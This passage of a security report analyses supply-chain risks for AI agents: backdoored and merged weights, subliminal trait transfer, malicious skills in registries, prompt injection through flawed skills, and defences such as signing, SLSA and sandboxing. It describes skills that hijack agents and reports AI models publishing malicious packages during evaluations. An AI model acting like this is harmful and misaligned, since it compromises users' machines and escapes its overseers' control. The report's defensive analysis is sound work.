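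Backdoor removal has improved since 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites work on targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity during training, not only its prompts, and teaches the model to behave well anyway. This made removal more effective in the tested models, even though the researchers didn't use the trigger. *DualSentinel* (2026) lists other repairs, including fine-tuning on clean data, deleting suspicious weights and merging with a clean model. Researchers in an experiment can test a repair by entering the trigger, but a user who doesn't know the trigger has no direct way to tell a repaired model from one that still has its backdoor.

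### Backdoors in adapters and merged models

A backdoor can be written as a difference between two sets of weights, and *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) uses this to explain how it passes through a merge:

backdoor vector = weights of the backdoored model − weights of its clean counterpart

Adding the backdoor vector to a model injects the backdoor, and subtracting it weakens the attack. If someone averages five models derived from the same base model and one contains a backdoor, the merged model receives the backdoor vector at a fifth of its strength. That may or may not be enough for the backdoor to work, because behaviour doesn't change in proportion to the weights. *Backdoor Vectors* also reports that an attacker can combine several such vectors into one that works better after merging. Subtraction is hard to use as a defence because someone who downloads a model rarely has its clean counterpart.

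Ordinary tests of a merged model can easily miss a backdoor. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that merged a backdoored adapter with a useful one. The two adapters changed different parts of the network, so they hardly interfered with each other. Accuracy on the useful task changed by about one percentage point or less, so a user who checked only that task would have noticed nothing. The attack's effect on safety is harder to judge for one of the models, a small Llama, because it had refused at most 2% of harmful requests before the merge.

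A user who merges models may not know which model has a backdoor. In *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (2024), the backdoored image classifiers were accurate on ordinary images, and a defender had access only to the finished weights.

### Learning a trait from unrelated data

Training on another model's output looks safer than copying its weights, because people can read and filter the output first. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect that gets past such a filter, which they called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in these steps:

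1. A *teacher* model receives an instruction to love cats, then continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. A *student* model, which never sees the instruction, trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often chose the teacher's animal, although the training data never mentioned animals.

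One explanation, which *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) attributes to Cloud and colleagues, requires that teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose a small change v to those weights gave the teacher its trait. On any set of prompts, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jv, where the matrix J records how much each output responds to each weight. A training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJv (if squared error measures the gap). The overlap between this change and v is

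v · JᵀJv = |Jv|² ≥ 0

This can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the trait, whatever the prompts are about. If the student started from different weights, its J would be different and the argument would fail. The argument fits the cat experiment only loosely, because an instruction produced the trait there and the teacher's weights stayed the same.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behaviour. Before training, a Qwen model named the wolf as its favourite animal 8.9% of the time. After training with a rank-32 adapter, it did so 50.4% of the time, but the figure was only 1.0% with rank 2 and 10.3% with rank 512. When they trained all the weights instead of an adapter, the effect disappeared. The rank-32 figure also dropped to 12.9% when the model was trained with Qwen's standard system prompt but answered without any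 system prompt.

Other follow-ups suggest that the teacher and student may not need to share starting weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer in every condition tested, including between two Pythia models of different sizes, which can't have started from the same weights. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen and a Llama student on the same million number lists from a cat-loving Qwen teacher. The Qwen student named the cat in 57–80% of answers. The Llama student did so in only a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. Each setting had a single run. Nief and colleagues saw no effect in Llama 3.1, and the much larger dataset in this experiment may explain part of the difference.

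*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a reason transfer between different models would be weaker. Adding a suitable direction to a model's internal activity can push it towards a trait such as loving cats. Across ten traits, such a direction helped a model predict text it had written itself more reliably than text from another model. A shared starting model therefore seems to strengthen transfer, at least for lists of numbers, without being strictly necessary.

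Ordinary text may be a greater concern than numbers, since agents learn from far more of it. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* describes a study by Draganov and colleagues in which a dataset of concise answers passed biases between different families of models, and none of the defences they tried could reliably detect the biases in the data. Most of these experiments use harmless preferences, and a preference for cats is easier to measure than a tendency to write insecure code. The experiments still give developers good reason to record which model wrote their training data and to test the student's behaviour as well as filter the text.

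### What the usual checks establish for weights

The checks that apply to source code also exist for weights, but some of them establish much less:

| Check | Source code | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | A reviewer can read every line and sometimes prove that a harmful action is impossible | Tools find some triggers, but finding none is weak evidence that there are none |
| Testing | Limits the failure rate on similar inputs; can miss a deliberate trigger | The same, with a much wider range of possible inputs |
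| Signing | Shows who approved the file and that nobody has changed it since | The same |
| Rollback | Can often remove one change and keep later ones | Can restore a saved version exactly, but can't cleanly remove one update from a series |

A signature is as strong for weights as for code, because both are strings of bytes. But a user can also read a signed source file and use a second compiler to check whether an executable matches it. With signed weights, the user relies almost entirely on the signer's honesty and knowledge of the training data. An honest developer who trained on poisoned examples would sign a backdoored model in good faith.

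How easily outside weights can be rolled back depends on how they were added. An adapter that the user keeps as a separate file is the easiest to undo, because W₀ never changed and the scaffold can stop loading the adapter. Once the user has merged the adapter and trained the result further, there is no separate part to remove. The user can still restore a complete saved copy of the earlier weights, but the model then loses everything it has learned since that copy was made.

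As with skills, rollback also has to cover what the rejected model produced, including any approvals it gave to other code. If another model has trained on the rejected model's output, that other model's developers would have to restore an earlier version too, and they may not know where the training data came from.

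## Field evidence: what public registries hold and what has gone wrong

In the experiments, researchers supplied the harmful material themselves, so the results can't show how much of it an agent would meet in ordinary use. Public skill registries are the best place to look because researchers can download and examine a whole registry. Published estimates of the malicious share vary widely, with one count at 11.9% and another at 0.16%. A third figure, 13.4%, is often quoted but isn't a count of malicious skills.

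### Counts from the registries

The 11.9% figure comes from the security company Koi (2026), which audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and classed 341 as malicious. One of its researchers validated every finding, but this is a vendor's own count, and Koi used the same report to introduce a tool for checking skills. Koi attributes 335 of the 341 to what appears to be a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. Of the other 2,522 skills, 6 (0.24%) were malicious. The 11.9% therefore mostly reflects how many similar skills one group uploaded.

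By 16 February 2026, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, or about 7.7%. The number of malicious skills had more than doubled, but their share had fallen because the marketplace had grown faster.

Snyk, another security vendor, studied ClawHub at almost the same time. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, report that Snyk's scanner raised at least one critical alarm on 534 of 3,984 skills (13.4%). The team confirmed by hand that 76 skills (1.9%) were malicious, but did not have time to review every flagged skill. Koi's 341 could all be among the 534 flagged skills, so the two vendors' results may not conflict.

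The 13.4% is the share of skills that Snyk's scanner flagged with a critical alarm, for hidden instructions, malicious code or suspicious downloads. These are signs of malice rather than of honest mistakes, and in most of the 534 cases nobody has confirmed either. Yang and colleagues later cited the figure as the share of skills with critical security flaws. Snyk's own summary refers to critical "issues", which makes that reading easy. Snyk reports that each kind of alarm caught 90–100% of the confirmed malicious skills, but the team had found those skills by reviewing what the scanner flagged, so this rate is little help in estimating how many the scanner missed.

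In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) required stronger evidence. They collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from two registries that index public GitHub repositories. They used text patterns and a language model to flag 4,287 skills as suspicious, then ran each one in a sandbox baited with fake credentials, where 762 behaved suspiciously. Two reviewers agreed that 157 were malicious, or 0.16% of the collection.

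The count of 157 is a minimum, and it's hard to tell how far it falls below the true number. Each run lasted at most 60 seconds. The researchers later examined a tenth of the suspicious skills they had not confirmed and judged that 1.9% of these were attacks they had missed. Another 93.2% contained triggers that had stayed dormant during the run. If the sample is representative, adding only the missed attacks would raise the total to about 235 skills, or 0.24%. If every dormant trigger also concealed an attack, the share would exceed 4%, but that seems very unlikely because ordinary programs also wait for particular conditions.

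The registries removed all 157 skills after Liu and colleagues reported them, which the researchers treat as independent confirmation. This confirmation is rather weak, because a registry loses almost nothing by removing one reported skill out of tens of thousands.

*MalSkills* (2026) reports a larger scan, of about 150,000 skills from seven registries. Its scanner flagged 620 skills, and two of the researchers read these and confirmed 400 as malicious, roughly 0.27% of all those scanned. All seven registries held malicious skills, even the registries that claimed to check their listings.

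Firmis Labs' *Research Report Q1 2026* (2026) comes from a little-known vendor and deserves less weight, but it shows how far a headline figure can exceed the number of confirmed malware cases. Its scanner flagged 6,943 of 40,059 ClawHub skills (17%), including 2,549 with critical findings. The company confirmed 89 serious findings, of which 59 were passwords or keys that the skills exposed, 16 were test material for scanners, and 14 were active malware.

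| Source | Where and when | Skills | Flagged | Confirmed malicious | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi (vendor) | ClawHub, early February 2026 | 2,857 | Not given | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi (vendor) | ClawHub, mid-February 2026 | Over 10,700 | Not given | 824 | About 7.7% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (vendor) | Mainly ClawHub, early February 2026 | 3,984 | 534 | 76 | 1.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues | ClawHub, 2026 | 66,157 | Not given | 627 | 0.95% |
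| *MalSkills* | Seven registries, by March 2026 | About 150,000 | 620 | 400 | 0.27% |
| Liu and colleagues | Two GitHub indexes, January 2026 | 98,380 | 4,287 | 157 | 0.16% |
| Firmis Labs (vendor) | ClawHub, early 2026 | 40,059 | 2,549 critical | 14 | 0.03% |

The figures in the last column differ partly because the studies examined different registries at different times. Authors publish directly on ClawHub, whereas the two indexes gather skills from GitHub. Koi and Snyk also examined ClawHub while it was small and ClawHavoc was active. Later counts include many more ordinary skills and omit skills the marketplace had already removed. Only 8 of Snyk's 76 were still available when it published.

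The teams also required different kinds of proof. Liu and colleagues confirmed a skill only if they saw it misbehave, but the reviewers of the 620 flagged skills could judge a skill by what it was evidently written to do. A skill that waits for a particular user or date would therefore fail Liu and colleagues' test but might well meet the reviewers' standard.

Repeated uploads make all these rates less informative than the sample sizes suggest. One publisher made 85 of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues identified, each imitating a different brand. *MalSkillBench* (2026) concludes that its 703 malicious skills from ClawHub reflect a few large campaigns. In an estimate of how often attackers target a marketplace, the 335 ClawHavoc skills are closer to one observation than to 335. Users also don't install skills at random, so their risk depends more on what they search for. A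 person looking for a cryptocurrency tool in February 2026 faced a much higher risk than average.

A single campaign can also change how often a scanner's alarms are correct. Fewer than 4% of the alarms from Zhao and colleagues' scanner were correct at their 0.95% rate of malicious skills, but about 35% would be correct at the 11.9% rate that Koi reported. An operator who set a policy for handling alarms in a month with few malicious skills could find it badly wrong a few weeks later.

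### Skills with honest mistakes

The word "vulnerability" adds to the confusion about these figures. Liu and colleagues count 632 vulnerabilities in the 157 malicious skills in their study, but they use the word for things the attackers did on purpose, such as collecting passwords. More often, it means a mistake by an honest author that somebody else could exploit.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, looked for mistakes of this kind in all 48,682 skills that ClawHub held in March 2026. They consider prompt injection against a user who has installed a skill that is flawed but not malicious. The agent takes a value from a web page or email that the attacker controls and passes it to the skill, and the flaw makes the skill run it as a command.

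Automatic analysis flagged 848 skills. The researchers read them all and confirmed that 315, or 0.65% of the registry, contained an exploitable path from the agent's input to command execution. A second reviewer's labels for the 848 agreed only moderately with the first's, mainly because it was often unclear whether the agent or the person who set up the skill would control a particular setting. The count is still probably low, because the main analysis covered only Python and JavaScript. When the researchers added two file types they had overlooked, they confirmed another 32.

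These flaws don't seem to be disguised malware. Automated checks found signs of malice, such as hidden text, in 13 of the 315 skills, but the researchers read those 13 and judged none malicious. One flawed skill, a reading tool, asks a language model to write code for finding a book's chapters, then runs whatever code it gets back. Its author evidently meant to help readers, but instructions hidden in a book's text could lead the tool to run an attacker's program, with access to the user's keys and to secrets that other skills had stored.

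**Flaws in dependencies.** Known vulnerabilities in other people's packages were far more common but mattered much less. Li and colleagues could determine exact package versions for 3,128 skills, and 1,555 of these (49.6%) depended on a version with a publicly recorded vulnerability. The agent's input could reach the vulnerable function in only 47 of those skills. Most of the affected packages weren't used when the skill ran. The author had either listed them without ever using them or needed them only for development or testing. Many of the other vulnerabilities let an attacker overload a server, which doesn't matter much for a script on a user's machine.

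Sandbox tests showed the same pattern. The researchers exploited 21 of 22 flaws in skills' own code and none of the 14 in dependencies. They chose these cases partly for variety, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the exact rates.

A gate that checks only a skill's list of packages would therefore do badly. It would reject 1,555 skills, of which only 47 had a dependency flaw the agent could reach. It would also admit 279 of the 315 skills with an exploitable flaw in their own code, because only 36 of those also had a dependency problem. These results are not a reason to stop monitoring dependencies for malicious code. Li and colleagues excluded three warnings about releases that were themselves malicious, and a malicious package can do harm during installation even if the skill never calls it.

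Authors rarely repaired these dependencies. Of the 1,555 affected skills, 78.3% had at least one vulnerability that was already public when the author published the skill. These vulnerabilities had typically been known for 676 days. Six months after the first scan, authors had upgraded or removed the vulnerable package in only 1.7% of cases, although 55% of the skills had a new version by then.

People evidently spread faulty code by copying, much as the agents in *EVOMAL* spread harmful code by imitation. One author put the same list of 127 packages into 40 skills, and that list accounts for most of the vulnerable exact versions that the researchers found in Python skills. They also found 2,538 groups of nearly identical skills, about a fifth of which included skills from more than one author.

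**Flaws in the agent itself.** Li and colleagues also ran 200 of the flagged skills with a live agent based on GPT-4o-mini. The attacker's command ran in 97 cases. In 95 of them, the agent had placed the attacker's text directly in its own command line, and the computer ran the command before the skill started. When the researchers gave the agent a safer way to launch programs, the attack worked through a flaw in the skill in only 10 of the 97 cases.

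Reviewing the skills could not have prevented most of this, since 56 of the 97 had no confirmed flaw. The risk came from the scaffold, and adopting a skill only created an opportunity for it. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, so the 48.5% rate may not apply to current agents. In a small pilot test, the stronger GPT-4o refused values that looked like code but accepted some that looked like ordinary web addresses or dates.

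### ClawHavoc

The ClawHavoc skills posed as cryptocurrency wallets, video summarisers, automatic updaters and similar tools. Several dozen had names that users could mistake for those of the marketplace's own software. The skills' documentation looked professional and told users to first install another program, which was malware. On Apple computers, it could steal saved passwords, browser data, private messages and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets.

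The campaign depended on people assuming that a well-presented listing in the official marketplace was safe to follow. The skill itself had to contain almost nothing harmful, since the malware was on other sites. A sandbox around the agent might not have helped, because the instructions told people to install the program themselves. Koi does not report the number of victims.

Six other skills in Koi's audit worked differently. Two offered a search tool for a prediction market that seemed to function, but a line hidden in the working code gave an outsider control of the machine whenever someone ran a search. Testing the search would therefore have compromised the tester's own machine. A third posed as a weather tool and sent out the configuration file that held the agent's secrets.

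Removing a malicious skill from a registry doesn't stop its author from uploading it again. Snyk's researchers saw attackers republish the same malicious skill under new names or accounts, and traced more than 40 similar skills to one party that generated them automatically. A blocklist of known skills helps against old copies but misses new uploads.

### A page that changed after review

In June 2026 the security firm AIR demonstrated that a skill can become harmful without any change to its own files. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR wrote a skill supposedly for building web pages with one of Google's design tools. For setup, the skill sent the agent to an outside page, which at first led to the tool's real documentation. AIR proposed the skill to a popular GitHub collection, whose maintainers accepted it after a few days. AIR then advertised it on Instagram and, once many people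 had installed it, replaced the page with instructions for the agent to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address.

Every scanner that AIR tried had passed the skill. One of the verdicts is public. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026) rated the skill safe on 2 May 2026, the day the registry skills.sh first recorded it, but noted that it relied on external downloads. The verdict may have been right about the page at the time. The mistake was to assume that a review still holds when somebody else can rewrite part of what was reviewed.

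AIR says that the skill reached about 26,000 agents. The Hacker News points out that nobody has confirmed this independently and that AIR was about to launch its own marketplace. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, also attributes the number to AIR. The registry's page, skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026), later showed 27,500 installs, which makes a figure of that size plausible. But the install count doesn't measure how many agents later fetched the altered page and ran the script.

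The same registry page displayed 37,600 GitHub stars. They belonged to the whole collection, which held 156 skills when AIR joined it, but they made a new skill by an unknown author look popular. An agent that ranked skills by stars, as ToolRosella does with repositories, would have placed AIR's skill above an honest one in a smaller collection.

The evidence is stronger for the method than for the numbers. Three weeks earlier, the security company Trail of Bits had got malicious skills past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh. Attackers in real campaigns had also been submitting clean skills and hosting the harmful part elsewhere.

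Honest publishers use changeable links as well. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that runs every few hours without supervision. It checks Moltbook's website for a new version and, if there is one, tells the agent to replace its stored instructions with it. They estimate that Moltbook's operator could use this to take over agents belonging to 1.5 million users. The operator may be trustworthy, and nobody has reported such an attack from it, but anyone who broke into the website would gain the same power. A scan of the skill at installation would not reveal what it would later fetch. Snyk's scanner found that 2.9% of ClawHub skills had outside dependencies that nobody could verify.

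### Scanned registries and pinned versions

*MalSkills* reports that skills.sh was using three outside scanning services by March 2026. Reports of a malicious campaign on the registry followed in August. A skill is therefore not proven safe just because it is listed on a registry that scans its listings.

Users can guard against content that changes by pinning a version, which means telling the software to accept only one exact release. Pinning helps only if something checks that the code that arrives is the code somebody approved. In Plugin4Shell, reported in September 2026, the system did not verify the version it had pinned, though users had assumed that naming a version guaranteed they would get it.

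### When the supplier is genuine

A verified version can still be malicious if the harm enters before the supplier releases it. Two older attacks on ordinary software show how.

In 2020, investigators discovered that attackers had inserted a backdoor into Orion, a network-management program sold by SolarWinds, during the company's build process. SolarWinds had then signed the result and distributed it as a routine update. The signature correctly showed that the update came from SolarWinds, but customers had assumed that an update from the real supplier contained only what the supplier intended.

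An attacker using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years making useful contributions to xz, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, and became one of its maintainers. Early in 2024 the attacker released two versions containing a backdoor. Andres Freund, a software engineer, found it after noticing that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. The discovery depended heavily on luck, since the delay was a side effect that a more careful attacker might have avoided.

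The released xz package also contained code that the backdoor needed but that was missing from the public source repository. Reading the repository would not have been enough to find the attack, but comparing it with the package would have revealed a difference. This problem is related to the one that Wheeler's double-compiling addresses, but simpler. Provenance could have correctly shown that the package came from an authorised maintainer, but that would not have exposed the attack.

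### Who installs the code, and who is harmed

None of the registry studies counts victims, and the number of installations can be a poor substitute. About 18,000 SolarWinds customers installed the compromised update, but the attackers broke into only about a hundred companies and nine US federal agencies. The ratio could be quite different for skills, where the theft is often automatic. Download counts are even less reliable. Li and colleagues note that automatic copying of the registry inflates them, and Snyk's researchers warn that sellers of malicious skills can inflate them deliberately.

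Most of the known malicious skills steal from the user. Data theft accounts for 89.8% of the 400 cases in *MalSkills*. Credential theft and malicious installers are also the most common attacks among the 82 skills with hidden payloads in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026). These attackers mainly use the agent as a convenient way into the machine. Registry counts are therefore good evidence that theft happens, but we can't infer much from them about how often outside code changes an agent's later behaviour.

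Liu and colleagues classed 16 of their 157 skills as mainly attempts to control the agent itself, and 8 more combined this with running code from elsewhere. One told the agent to copy an outsider into emails without mentioning it to the user. Another redirected every request meant for the agent's language model to an outside server, which answered with a different model. The agent's scaffold, tools and memory could stay the same while a stranger's model made its decisions. Two other skills did nothing until a codeword activated them, so triggers of the kind that random testing misses already exist in public registries.

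Liu and colleagues found 84.2% of the attack techniques in the skills' main instruction files and only 8.5% in their scripts. Instruction files can also contain commands for the agent to run, so these figures don't cleanly separate written instructions from code. Even so, a reviewer who opened only the scripts would have missed most of the attack techniques.

People seem to have installed most of the skills. Yang and colleagues describe three ways skills reach engineers at Transurban, an Australian toll-road company: public marketplaces, cloned open-source repositories, and files that colleagues pass from one project to another. Skills from any of these sources rarely went through the scanning, review or origin checks that the company's approved libraries receive. Files from colleagues are easy to overlook because they feel internal, even if the colleague found them on a marketplace.

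Few of the documented incidents show an agent finding and adopting code on its own initiative. Koi wrote its report in the voice of an OpenClaw bot that says it regularly fetched new skills from ClawHub, but the report doesn't say that bot was infected. The Moltbook skill comes closer because agents replace their instructions without asking anyone, although a user normally has to install the skill first. Agents that search for tools by themselves may be less exposed to Instagram advertising but more exposed to borrowed stars and well-written descriptions. The registry figures don't show which effect is larger.

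### AI systems as suppliers

An AI system can also be the source of malicious code. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, an agent submitted malicious code to a real project. Submitted code reaches a project's users only if a maintainer accepts it, so the submission alone was an attempted supply-chain attack, not a successful one. It still left people outside the test responsible for catching the code.

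In the other known case, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. One of the models, Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems. Such evaluations rest on the assumption that a model's actions stay inside the test environment, which the misconfiguration undermined.

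Both cases arose from tests of what AI systems can do, so they are poor evidence of how often agents publish harmful code in ordinary work. But they show that a sandbox has to protect outsiders from the agent as well as the agent from outside code. If one agent publishes a package and another adopts it, a mistake in the first agent's isolation becomes a supply-chain problem for the second agent's owner, even if that owner configured everything correctly.

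Open-source projects have relied on trust taking a long time to earn, and AI suppliers could also weaken this protection. Jia Tan needed more than two years of patient, competent work to become a maintainer of one project. An agent that could do such work with little effort might build a good record in many projects at once. No documented case shows this yet, but as agents get better at writing patches, the quality of a newcomer's earlier patches will probably become less useful to maintainers as evidence of trustworthiness.

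## Engineering practice: provenance, isolation and reversible adoption

Programmers relied on strangers' code long before AI agents did, and they built tools to make this safer. Some tools establish where a file came from, and others limit what it can do. Both kinds work without having to detect malicious code, which scanners and language models often miss. But each provides only a narrow assurance, which people often overestimate.

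### Hashes and pinned versions

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same result. If an operator records a file converter's hash when approving it, the agent can recalculate the hash before each use and reject the file if even one bit has changed. A match shows that the file is the approved one, but not who wrote it or whether approving it was wise.

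Pinning a version number is weaker than pinning a hash. A version number such as 2.3.1 is only a label, so the user relies on the registry to supply the same file for it every time. Plugin4Shell exploited a system that did not check this. A hash is computed from the file's contents, so nobody can attach it to a different file. A *lockfile* lists the exact version and hash of every component in an installation, including those that other components need.

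The hash covers only the bytes that went into it. The skill that the security firm AIR planted would have matched its hash even after AIR replaced the outside page. Pinning also delays repairs, because a pinned converter keeps its known bugs until somebody approves a newer version.

### Signatures and Sigstore

A publisher signs a file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes. It does not show that the code is safe, that the signer read it, or that the owner still controlled the key.

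Publishers can lose long-lived signing keys or have them stolen. Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software, replaces these with temporary keys. The publisher's automated build system first gets a *token*, a short-lived pass that proves its identity. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that links this identity to a temporary key. A public log records each signature, so publishers can look for signatures they did not make. Anyone who gets a valid token can still sign as the publisher.

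### Build records

Most people install packages that an automated system has built from source code. A signature on the package doesn't show what went into it. A *build record* is a signed statement of which system built the package, from which source repository and by which workflow (the script that runs the build). SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a public specification for such records. SLSA's *Build* sets out four levels:

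| Level | Requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | None |
| L1 | A record of how the package was built | Against mistakes |
| L2 | A signed record from a hosted build platform | Against tampering after the build |
| L3 | A hardened build platform | Against tampering during the build |

A level 2 record is already useful because an impostor who uploads a package under a familiar name can't produce a record linking it to the real project's repository.

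A May 2026 attack on TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries, showed what level 2 does not prevent. An outsider proposed a change to the project, and one of the project's workflows ran the outsider's code with the project's access. That code altered files in a cache that the release workflow also used. When the maintainers next ran a release, code in the altered files stole the workflow's identity token and used it to publish malicious packages. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that 84 malicious versions were published in six minutes. All had valid build records naming the correct repository and workflow.

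Some reports described these as level 3 records, a description that Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* attributes to the security company StepSecurity. SLSA replies in *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) that npm, the registry involved, provides only level 2. Level 3 requires that no build can corrupt a cache used by another or reach the platform's signing credentials, and the attack depended on doing both. SLSA has an interest in defending its top level, but its published requirements support its claim.

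As StepSecurity points out, a provenance record shows which pipeline produced a package, but not whether the pipeline behaved as intended. This is true at every SLSA level. A level 3 platform would build a backdoor into the package if a maintainer had put one in the source. Version 1.2 of the SLSA specification brings back a separate Source Track, which records how changes entered the source, including whether the required reviews took place. That record would not show whether the reviewers understood what they approved.

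An agent that checked only for a valid record from the expected workflow would have accepted all 84 versions. The malicious code exposed the attack by breaking the project's tests, which made the release runs fail even though packages were published during them. Outside researchers noticed within about 20 minutes. TanStack acknowledged that detection could have taken far longer if the tests had passed, so luck helped here, as it did with xz.

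An agent that waited a day before adopting any new release would have avoided these packages. The delay is a minor inconvenience, but it helps only if someone else examines the release in the meantime, and it holds back urgent security fixes.

### Reproducible builds and component lists

A build is *reproducible* if the same source, tools and settings always produce the same package, bit for bit. Anyone can then repeat the build elsewhere and compare the results. A match is strong evidence that the package came from the stated source. It doesn't rule out a backdoor in the source or in a compiler that everyone used. Wheeler's second compiler addresses the latter.

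SLSA also describes independent *rebuilders*, who publish their own builds so that users can avoid the original pipeline. For several attacks, the next table compares what a signature or build record would have shown with what a rebuild would have.

| Attack | What a signature or build record would have shown | Would a rebuild from the source have differed? |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | The real supplier | Yes, but outsiders did not have the source |
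| xz | An authorised maintainer | Yes, because the package contained code missing from the repository |
| TanStack | The correct repository and workflow | Yes |
| ClawHavoc skills | At most, the attacker's account | No, the skills were what their author had written |
| AIR's skill | At most, AIR's account | No, only an outside page had changed |

A component list, often called a software bill of materials, names every part of an installation and its version. Operators mainly use it to find which agents contain a package when a warning about that package arrives. It doesn't show whether the parts are safe. Matching a warning to the list can be difficult. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, point out that AI projects often use version labels such as "b7824" or "latest", which ordinary tools can't reliably compare with a range of affected versions. Code that an agent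 has copied into a tool of its own won't appear under its original name.

### What SkillFortify proves

None of these records describes what a skill can do. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents SkillFortify, which produces lockfiles and component lists for skills and also checks each skill against the access it declares.

SkillFortify extracts the commands, web addresses and code in a skill, infers the access they need, and compares it with the access the skill declares. The check covers eight kinds of resource, including files, the network and the command line, at four access levels: none, read, write and admin. If a converter declares that it only reads and writes files but its script also uploads data, the tool reports a violation because the inferred network access is higher than the declared level. Bhardwaj proves that if the tool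 reports no violations, no operation covered by the analysis exceeds the access the skill declared.

Proof-carrying code offers similar assurance, but its proof concerns the program's actual instructions. SkillFortify considers only the operations it can extract from the skill's text. SkillFortify's theorem doesn't cover commands that the skill assembles while running, addresses that it reads from a file, or harm that arises from how a language model interprets the skill's written instructions.

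The guarantee also depends on what a skill declares. OpenClaw doesn't require skills to declare their access, and a skill that declares full access can never exceed it. Even read access to the network can let a skill steal data, because a request for a web page can carry data in its address. Bhardwaj describes a sandbox that would enforce the declared limits while a skill runs, but it exists only as a design.

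Bhardwaj tested SkillFortify on 540 generated skills, half of them malicious. It flagged 250 of the 270 malicious skills (92.6%) and none of the harmless ones. With 270 harmless samples, the true false-alarm rate for similar skills could still be as high as about 1.4%. The 20 misses included all eight public skills that took a private skill's name and four of the eight skills whose names imitated popular ones. A tool has to compare names with an outside list to catch these.

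The test is weak evidence for the formal method. Bhardwaj reports that simple pattern matching accounted for all 250 detections and that tracking the flow of information added none. The patterns and the malicious test skills also came largely from the same documented attacks. The harmless test skills were built to contain nothing malicious, whereas real harmless skills often run programs and contact websites for good reasons. On a real marketplace, SkillFortify would probably miss more malicious skills and flag more harmless ones.

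### Sandboxes and the Terok environment

A sandbox can limit harm even if nobody has recognised the code as malicious. The limits are easy to choose for a converter, which can be allowed to read one folder and write to another, with no network connection, passwords or access keys. The folder restriction would have contained the archive tool in Shao and colleagues' study. A time limit stops a program that would otherwise run forever, but a malicious program can delay its harmful actions until after the trial.

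*Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) applies such limits to agents that write software. Its open-source system, Terok, treats the whole agent as untrusted, including the model, any instructions injected into it and the code it writes. Each task runs in its own container, an isolated environment on the user's machine where the agent can install and run any software. The team soon added three more safeguards, having first thought that the container would be enough.

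The first addition was a firewall that blocks outgoing connections to any destination the user hasn't allowed. This makes it much harder for malicious code to send data to a stranger, but the code could still send data out through an allowed site that accepts uploads.

The agent needs an access key to contact its language model, but malicious code in the container could steal any key the agent can read. Terok therefore keeps the real key outside the container, where a relay program adds it to each request. Malicious code can't copy the key, though it could presumably still run up charges by sending requests through the relay.

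Terok also gives the agent a substitute for the project's repository. The agent can save, merge or delete work there, but nothing reaches the real project until the user forwards it.

Terok's design assumes that the host computer, its operating system, the container software and the safeguards themselves are sound. It doesn't cover code that escapes from the container. Vyskočil and colleagues report no tests against attackers, so the case for Terok rests on the reasoning behind its design.

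The protection also ends when the user accepts the code. Terok contains a converter while the agent builds and tries it, but the forwarded version runs wherever the project runs, perhaps on a server with payroll data. A trial with nothing worth stealing is weak evidence of how the code will behave there. Keeping the limits in place after acceptance is safer, and it suits narrow tools like converters. But an email tool has to read messages and use the network, so even a well-designed sandbox leaves it with much of what an attacker would want.

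### Adopting a converter in stages

A procedure can combine these methods, giving outside code more authority as evidence about it accumulates. Suppose an agent finds a converter for old survey files in a public repository.

The agent's system first quarantines the download by storing it without running or installing it and recording its hash, origin and date. Installation has to wait because packages can run code during installation, as the malicious TanStack versions did. A day in quarantine protects against malicious releases that other people report quickly, but not against a backdoor in an obscure converter that nobody else is examining.

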